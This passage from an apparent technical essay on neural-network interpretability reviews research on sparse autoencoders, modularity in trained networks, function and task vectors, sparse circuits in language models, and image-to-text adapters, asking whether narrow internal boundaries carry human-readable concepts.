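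Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types of SAE explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and rare features are the most likely to be wrong. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

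### Features with holes in them

SAE units can also fail to activate where their concept applies. Barez and colleagues describe a unit that seems to detect words starting with S but fails on "short", because another unit detects "short" and has taken over part of the first unit's direction. This is called feature absorption, and training favours it because using one unit instead of two makes the code sparser. Anyone relying on the "starts with S" unit would get wrong answers for no visible reason, even though its description was accurate for most words.

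Feature splitting is a related problem in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with narrower ones. This can be an improvement if, say, a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But it can also lose the general concept.

Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that lost general features should come back if the dictionary grows enough, and some did. As the dictionary grew, their SAEs first got worse and then better at detecting words that start with "a". The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active units as the largest ones. Allowing too few active units therefore causes at least some splitting. This counts against the idea that a narrower code is more readable, because here loosening the limit restored a simple concept that the tighter limit had broken up.

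### What SAEs leave out

Even a good SAE doesn't fully reconstruct a model's activations. The best one that Korznikov and colleagues describe for Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 units active, missed 15% of the variation. The missing part could contain rare features, features that don't correspond to single directions, or many small errors with no meaning. Readability scores cover only the SAE's units, so a high average doesn't show whether the missing part is readable.

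Results on practical tasks have also been disappointing. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Smith and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues in which SAEs did poorly in applications, and other studies in which SAEs generalised badly. Barez and colleagues recommend using labelled examples to find the direction of a known concept. But *Position* defends using SAEs to "discover unknowns" (a phrase from its full title), meaning concepts nobody thought to label.

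That defence is reasonable, since a method given labels has an advantage at finding the labelled concept. But if an SAE unit were the network's own representation of a concept, it should detect that concept about as well as a direction found with labels. Absorption is one reason SAE units may detect concepts less well.

### The network's features or the autoencoder's?

Olah objected to defining features as things people understand, because that rules out features they don't. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might use a chemical structure that no one has recognised yet. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Under this definition, it is an empirical question whether people can understand a network's features and whether an SAE has found them.

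The common, stable features probably reflect the activations rather than the SAE. They reappear when the seed, dictionary size or training text changes, and removing them makes the network's predictions worse. It is less clear how much of their readability comes from training the network, because text alone can produce readable features in a transformer with random weights. Repeating the comparisons between seeds and dictionary sizes on untrained networks would help separate the effects of training from those of the text. The best evidence of learning so far is that features in later layers respond to more varied tokens in trained models but not in untrained ones.

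The finer divisions depend much more on the SAE. Its size and the number of active units can determine whether the unit for "starts with S" has an exception for "short" and whether three meanings of "transform" share a unit. Many of the rarer features depend on the random seed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating an SAE's dictionary as the network's one true set of features.

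SAEs themselves create the arrangement of roughly one concept per unit. The layers they are applied to usually mix features across units, and the concepts become easy to see only after the SAE has spread them over a much wider code. SAEs therefore support the claim that networks contain many human-interpretable concepts, but they provide little evidence that those concepts will be readable in a narrow layer.

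Researchers can also build the sparse code into the network. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that trains a language model and its SAE together while keeping the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular. Each activation then has a unique description in terms of the dictionary, and the model has to work with sparse combinations of the dictionary's features. These features would be part of the model as well as the SAE, because the designers made the model use them.

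## Boundaries and narrow passages in ordinary trained networks

Designers built most of the bottlenecks described so far into the network or added them after training. Deployed models usually have no deliberately built bottlenecks, so the conjecture is useful to researchers who study these models only if ordinary training leaves narrow boundaries and there is some way to find them.

### Two kinds of modularity

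Researchers looking for narrow boundaries have mostly looked for modules. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) distinguish two kinds of modularity. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with many connections within them and few between them. It is functionally modular if its parts do different jobs. Researchers can measure structural modularity from the connections alone, but to measure functional modularity they have to find out what each part does.

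The conjecture needs the groups to have few connections between them and to do different mixtures of jobs. Few connections might make a boundary narrow, but if the groups on either side do the same mixture of jobs, there is no reason to expect the messages between them to be about anything in particular.

### Do trained networks divide into clusters?

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modularity in networks that classify images. They used an algorithm to divide each network's neurons into 12 clusters, then calculated the normalised cut, or n-cut:

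n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of all its neurons' connections, counting those inside the cluster twice. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it. The score for twelve clusters ranges from 0, if they are isolated from each other, to 12, if none has internal connections. Simple networks with random weights scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so on average about 86% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it.

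A few strong weights can create clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

Training usually made the smaller networks more clusterable. Whether they were also more clusterable than their shuffled copies depended on the training method. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, helped in the simple networks. A larger network trained on small colour photographs became more clusterable only when the researchers also pruned it, deleting up to 90% of its weights. Six well-known networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

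This is good evidence that training creates some structure, but not that the structure includes narrow boundaries. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier account of this research, calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". There, five of the ten networks trained on small colour photographs were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies. The n-cut also sums connection strengths, which are a poor guide to how many bits the connections carry, because a weak connection can carry a precise signal if later layers amplify it.

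Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a task can be done separately. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. One group of networks gave the last digit of the pair's sum, a task where processing each half separately would help. Another group named a single digit that was shown twice. Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks that added were more clusterable than the networks that named digits, but their n-cuts were no lower.

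Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, asked whether clusters of neurons do anything recognisable. The tests measured how much a network's performance depended on a cluster and how consistently the cluster's neurons responded to the same features of the input. Some, but not all, of the clusters passed. The tests looked only within clusters, so they don't show what information passes between them.

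Designers can encourage modularity during training. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes how penalizing long connections, an idea borrowed from the brain, can make a network form clusters. But *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters lowers its accuracy and doesn't give the clusters meaningful roles. When groups of neurons were made to compete for inputs instead, accuracy stayed close to normal and the groups' activity came to correlate with the classes of input.

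### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman tested directly whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity. They built a network from two modules and gave each module an image of a handwritten digit. If both digits were odd or both were even, the network had to report one of them, and otherwise the other. Each module therefore needed to send the other only one bit, representing the familiar concept of whether its own digit was odd or even.

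The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which is 0 if every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections disappear. To measure specialisation, they checked how well a decoder could identify each digit from each module, how much deleting a module harmed recognition of each digit, and how a module's activations changed when only one digit changed.

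The modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, which researchers would normally consider very modular. At Q = 0.4, about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules exists. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with modules of 100 neurons. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, which leaves about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. With more connections than that, each module held nearly as much information about the other's digit as about its own, although one bit about the other's digit would have been enough for the task.

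Several other conditions encouraged specialisation, including smaller modules and a narrow layer of five neurons before the output. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same or when both modules received both images. It also changed over time, collapsing in networks with many connections between the modules as soon as the modules began to communicate.

These results count against the idea that training keeps messages as short as the task allows. They are weaker evidence about what the messages contained, because Béna and Goodman examined the modules and not the signals between them. If only "odd" or "even" had crossed, a decoder could have narrowed the other module's digit from ten possibilities to five. The strong specialisation they saw at extreme sparsity is consistent with this, so it is an indirect test of whether the messages carried only parity, but the networks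 could have sent some other small piece of information.

The 2021 experiments also show that decodability can be a weak test. When the researchers retrained a module's whole output layer, the module could recognise digits even if its own weights were random. They had to add the five-neuron layer to get a meaningful measurement.

### Do untrained networks start with few channels?

Wentworth's argument about scarce channels assumes that a network passes almost no information between its parts until training builds channels. MadHatter, the commenter who doubted this for transformers, tried to test it in the discussion under Wentworth's essay. The test estimated the mutual information between the activations of an untrained network and those of GPT-2, a trained model of the same size. GPT-2's activations stood in for knowledge of the world. The estimate fell from about 142 at the first layer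 to 98 at the last. If untrained networks discarded nearly everything, the estimate should have been close to zero.

MadHatter could not tell how much of this was error. The estimate fell as the number of samples rose, although it seemed to be levelling off above zero. Estimation error is a serious problem with this many activations. By the same formula, two unrelated sets of 768 activations would score about 30 if estimated from 10,000 samples. An untrained network could also score well just by passing on which token it had received, since GPT-2 received the same text.

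Wentworth thought it mattered more whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations. They did, but Wentworth and MadHatter disagreed about what this meant. Wentworth counted signals that always vary together as one channel, so a few dominant directions meant a few channels. MadHatter thought that every possible channel was open and that the channels merely carried similar content.

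MadHatter then calculated how small changes to an activation vector at the first layer affected the last layer. Many directions had almost no effect, but many others, not just a handful, had nearly as much effect as the strongest one. The calculation covered only two pairs of positions in one passage of text, and MadHatter noted that a proper answer would need many more. MadHatter measured only how much information gets through and did not apply any of the four tests of carrying a concept.

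### Passages between tokens

In a transformer, the boundaries between tokens are easy to locate. The model keeps a running list of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. Later layers can read anything that earlier layers added to the same token's stream. Information can move from one token to another only through attention heads, components that select earlier tokens and copy information from them.

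This makes attention a good place to look for messages. A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals, and then perform it for a new country. The examples and the new country are different tokens, so information about the task has to pass through attention heads.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) identified the attention heads that carry information about the task. They first recorded each head's average output at the last token of many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that Italy might be paired with Tokyo, which made the task hard to infer. As the model processed these shuffled prompts, they inserted the recorded averages one head at a time and measured how much each raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion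 parameters and 448 heads, they picked the ten heads with the largest effects across many tasks. The sum of those ten heads' average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

Adding a function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model often made the model perform the task without any examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the much larger Llama 2 70B. (These figures count only questions the models could answer when given examples.) The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector for capital cities it continued "you think of Amsterdam."

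This is strong evidence that the model causally uses the vector. The code is also simple in the sense that adding a single vector is enough to start the task. But the experiment doesn't show that the heads carry nothing else. Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which removes whatever varied from one prompt to the next, so the vector is cleaner than any single message. Each of GPT-J's heads also has room for much more, since it passes 256 activations, or up to 4,096 bits at 16 bits each, while picking one task from 40 takes about 5 bits.

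The researchers named the tasks and wrote the prompts to demonstrate them. A search like this can confirm that a network has a compact code for "give the capital", but it cannot find tasks that people have no name for, so it cannot show how common such tasks are.

### Reading a function vector

Todd and colleagues also passed each function vector through the model's output layer, which turns activations into words. The table lists some of the highest-scoring words, along with the accuracy of the original vector and of a vector rebuilt to match only the top 100 words.

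| Task | Top words | Original vector | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| Opposite | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| English to French | masc, embr and stray symbols | 44.7% | 4.8% |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% |

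For most tasks, a person could guess something about the task from the function vector's top words. But those words mainly show what kind of answer to expect, and vectors rebuilt from them usually worked badly, so the top words leave out most of what makes a function vector work.

The researchers could recombine the parts of some vectors. They added the vector for "copy the last word in the list" to the one for "give the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first word". The result should mean "give the capital of the last country", and it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 32% when GPT-J had ten examples in its prompt. The same method was correct only 6% of the time for translating the last word into French.

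In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with 12 tasks and six newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Vectors extracted from one wording of a task generally worked with other wordings. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best tasks lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the wording changed. Even vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time gave incoherent lists of words when passed through the output layer.

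Nadaf also used the output layer to look for the correct answer in the models' intermediate activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this method could not find the answer at any layer, even though the function vector worked. A more powerful, nonlinear decoder found it in five of the ten. Nadaf ran these searches on prompts that contained no examples, and without adding the function vector, so the model might never have worked out the answer. The incoherent word lists are therefore better evidence that function vectors are hard to read than the failed searches are.

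### When one vector isn't enough

Hendel and colleagues (2023) introduced a related method that takes the whole activation vector at the last token before the answer, called a task vector, and uses it to overwrite the corresponding activations in a prompt without examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines where in a prompt such vectors form, using three Gemma 3 models and prompts with a colon just before each answer. A linear decoder could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but only a few kinds of token, above all that colon, supplied vectors that could make a model perform the task in another prompt.

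The task was therefore decodable in many places where copying the activations had little or no effect. Someone monitoring the model could correctly identify the task as translation from a token that contributes little to the translation.

On 12 of 14 simple tasks, task vectors improved as the prompt included more examples. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples, the vectors for these two tasks recovered less than half the accuracy that the models had with the examples themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires keeping track of several things, which the model may not condense into one vector. People find counting to three as easy as naming a capital, so a network won't necessarily condense a concept into one vector just because people find it simple.

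*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why task vectors sometimes fail. It shows that in a simplified transformer, a task vector acts like a single worked example blended from all the examples in the prompt. From one example, this transformer can learn only a rank-one matrix, whose outputs are all multiples of one fixed vector. To turn x into y and also y into x, both would have to be multiples of that vector, and this works only if y = x or y = −x.

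Their example is swapping the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". With examples in its prompt, Llama 7B got every letter right. With a task vector it scored 55%, because it usually picked the right letter but often put it in the wrong case. It scored 91% on the one-way task "make upper case" and 99% on "make lower case". Task vectors also worked for copying a letter and fairly well for giving opposites, which roughly fit the two exceptions. The proof doesn't cover real language models, but it correctly predicted where they would fail.

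In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found a clear case where a model did not causally use task information at the position where it could be decoded. They gave Llama 3.2 3B prompts with five examples of one of eight tasks. A simple decoder identified the task from the last token of the final example with 100% accuracy. But replacing that token's activations at any one of the 28 layers with activations from a different task never made the model switch tasks.

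Replacing the activations of all the example tokens at once in layer 8 worked 96% of the time for one pair of tasks. A similar replacement, limited to the example answers, worked 16.7% of the time on average across all 56 pairs. Success depended heavily on the format of the answer. Vectors for writing a word in capitals did not transfer to the same task with a full stop added. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores output templates more than abstract tasks.

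Cheng and Zhang's result is consistent with the success of function vectors, because their prompts still contained examples of a competing task, whereas Todd and colleagues added a vector to prompts that gave the model no usable examples. A single vector can apparently supply a missing task more easily than it can override one that is present in many tokens. Someone who monitored only one of those tokens would see one copy of the task information, and editing that copy alone would not change the model's output.

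### A circuit for closing quotation marks

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models with much narrower passages. During training, the researchers forced the vast majority of weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without stopping it from doing the task, and called what remained a circuit.

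One task comes from the programming language Python, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this works in four steps:

1. One activation in the residual stream represents single quotation marks, and another represents double ones.
2. Two neurons in the first layer turn these into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type.
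3. At the end of the string, attention in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
4. The model predicts a closing mark of the same type.

The circuit uses just five residual channels, OpenAI's term for individual activations in the residual stream. These are unrelated to the residual channels that carry extra information past named concepts. The attention step uses one query-key channel, which determines where to read from, and one value channel, which determines what to copy. Only one value passes from the opening mark to the end of the string, and it represents a concept any programmer would recognise.

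Of the results on language models, this comes closest to what the conjecture predicts. Single units represent single concepts, and the model's output depends causally on them. The circuit still works when the rest of the model is removed, and deleting the circuit's few connections makes the model fail. But OpenAI tested only one type of prompt, so the results don't show whether the same units carry other information when the model processes other text.

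The narrowness also came from the training method. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares the sparse models with ordinary dense ones that predict text about equally well. On the same simple tasks, the dense models' circuits were about 16 times larger on average, so ordinary training had not produced such narrow passages. Making the weights sparser in a model of fixed size made it more interpretable but less capable, while larger sparse models could do better on both.

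OpenAI could only partly explain the circuits behind more complicated behaviour. For example, a sparse model works out a variable's type by copying the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, then later using the name to find the type and copy it back. OpenAI also notes that its models are much smaller than frontier models and that large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted.

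*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) raises the concern that finding a circuit by removing parts of a model while optimising what remains can create one that the original model did not use. The method found circuits that scored well even on a nonsense task. In other cases, the circuit lacked attention patterns that mattered in the full model, or one of its units played a different role than in the full model.

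Deleting a circuit from the full model only partly answers this. It shows that the units matter there, but they could matter for a different reason from the one the circuit suggests. Powerful decoders pose a similar problem, since they can make a network appear to follow an algorithm that it doesn't.

OpenAI has also trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that convert between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. This might allow people to study the dense model through the sparse one, which is easier to interpret. OpenAI also suggests extracting sparse circuits directly from existing dense models, which are more efficient to run than sparse ones.

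### A fact with no readable steps

Some computations may have no concepts in their intermediate steps. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The first layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name. Several layers later, a linear decoder can read the sport from the activations at the end of the name. Later layers use this information to produce the answer.

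The researchers could not find readable steps in the layers between the name and the sport, and suggested that memorised facts may inherently lack them. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so the network has to store the connection separately for each athlete, and no intermediate concept would make that easier. If they are right, a boundary halfway through such a lookup would carry an unfamiliar encoding, however narrow the boundary was. This is consistent with the argument from natural abstractions, because there is no general pattern in the world for the intermediate layers to summarise.

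### From images to words

Many models that answer questions about pictures consist of an image encoder and a language model joined by a small network called an adapter. Engineers often train the two large parts separately, so the adapter is a clear boundary between networks trained on different data. It is usually not very narrow, since one image becomes a long series of vectors, each as wide as the vector for a word. But it is a good place to test whether concepts that people use pass from one network to the other.

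Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied an adapter trained to connect an image encoder to GPT-J, whose weights stayed fixed. The words closest to the adapter's outputs had little to do with the picture. Inside GPT-J, they found neurons that responded to particular things in images and promoted the matching words, and switching these neurons off changed the captions. The readable concepts therefore appeared after the boundary between the two models, not at the boundary itself.

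*LatentLens* (Krojer et al., 2026) suggests that the outputs seemed unreadable partly because of the decoder. It compared image vectors with the activations that a language model computes for words in full sentences, instead of with vectors for isolated words. In all the models studied, most of the image vectors matched recognisable descriptions. This shows that the concepts can be decoded, but not that each vector carries only one concept or that the language model uses the concept named in the description.
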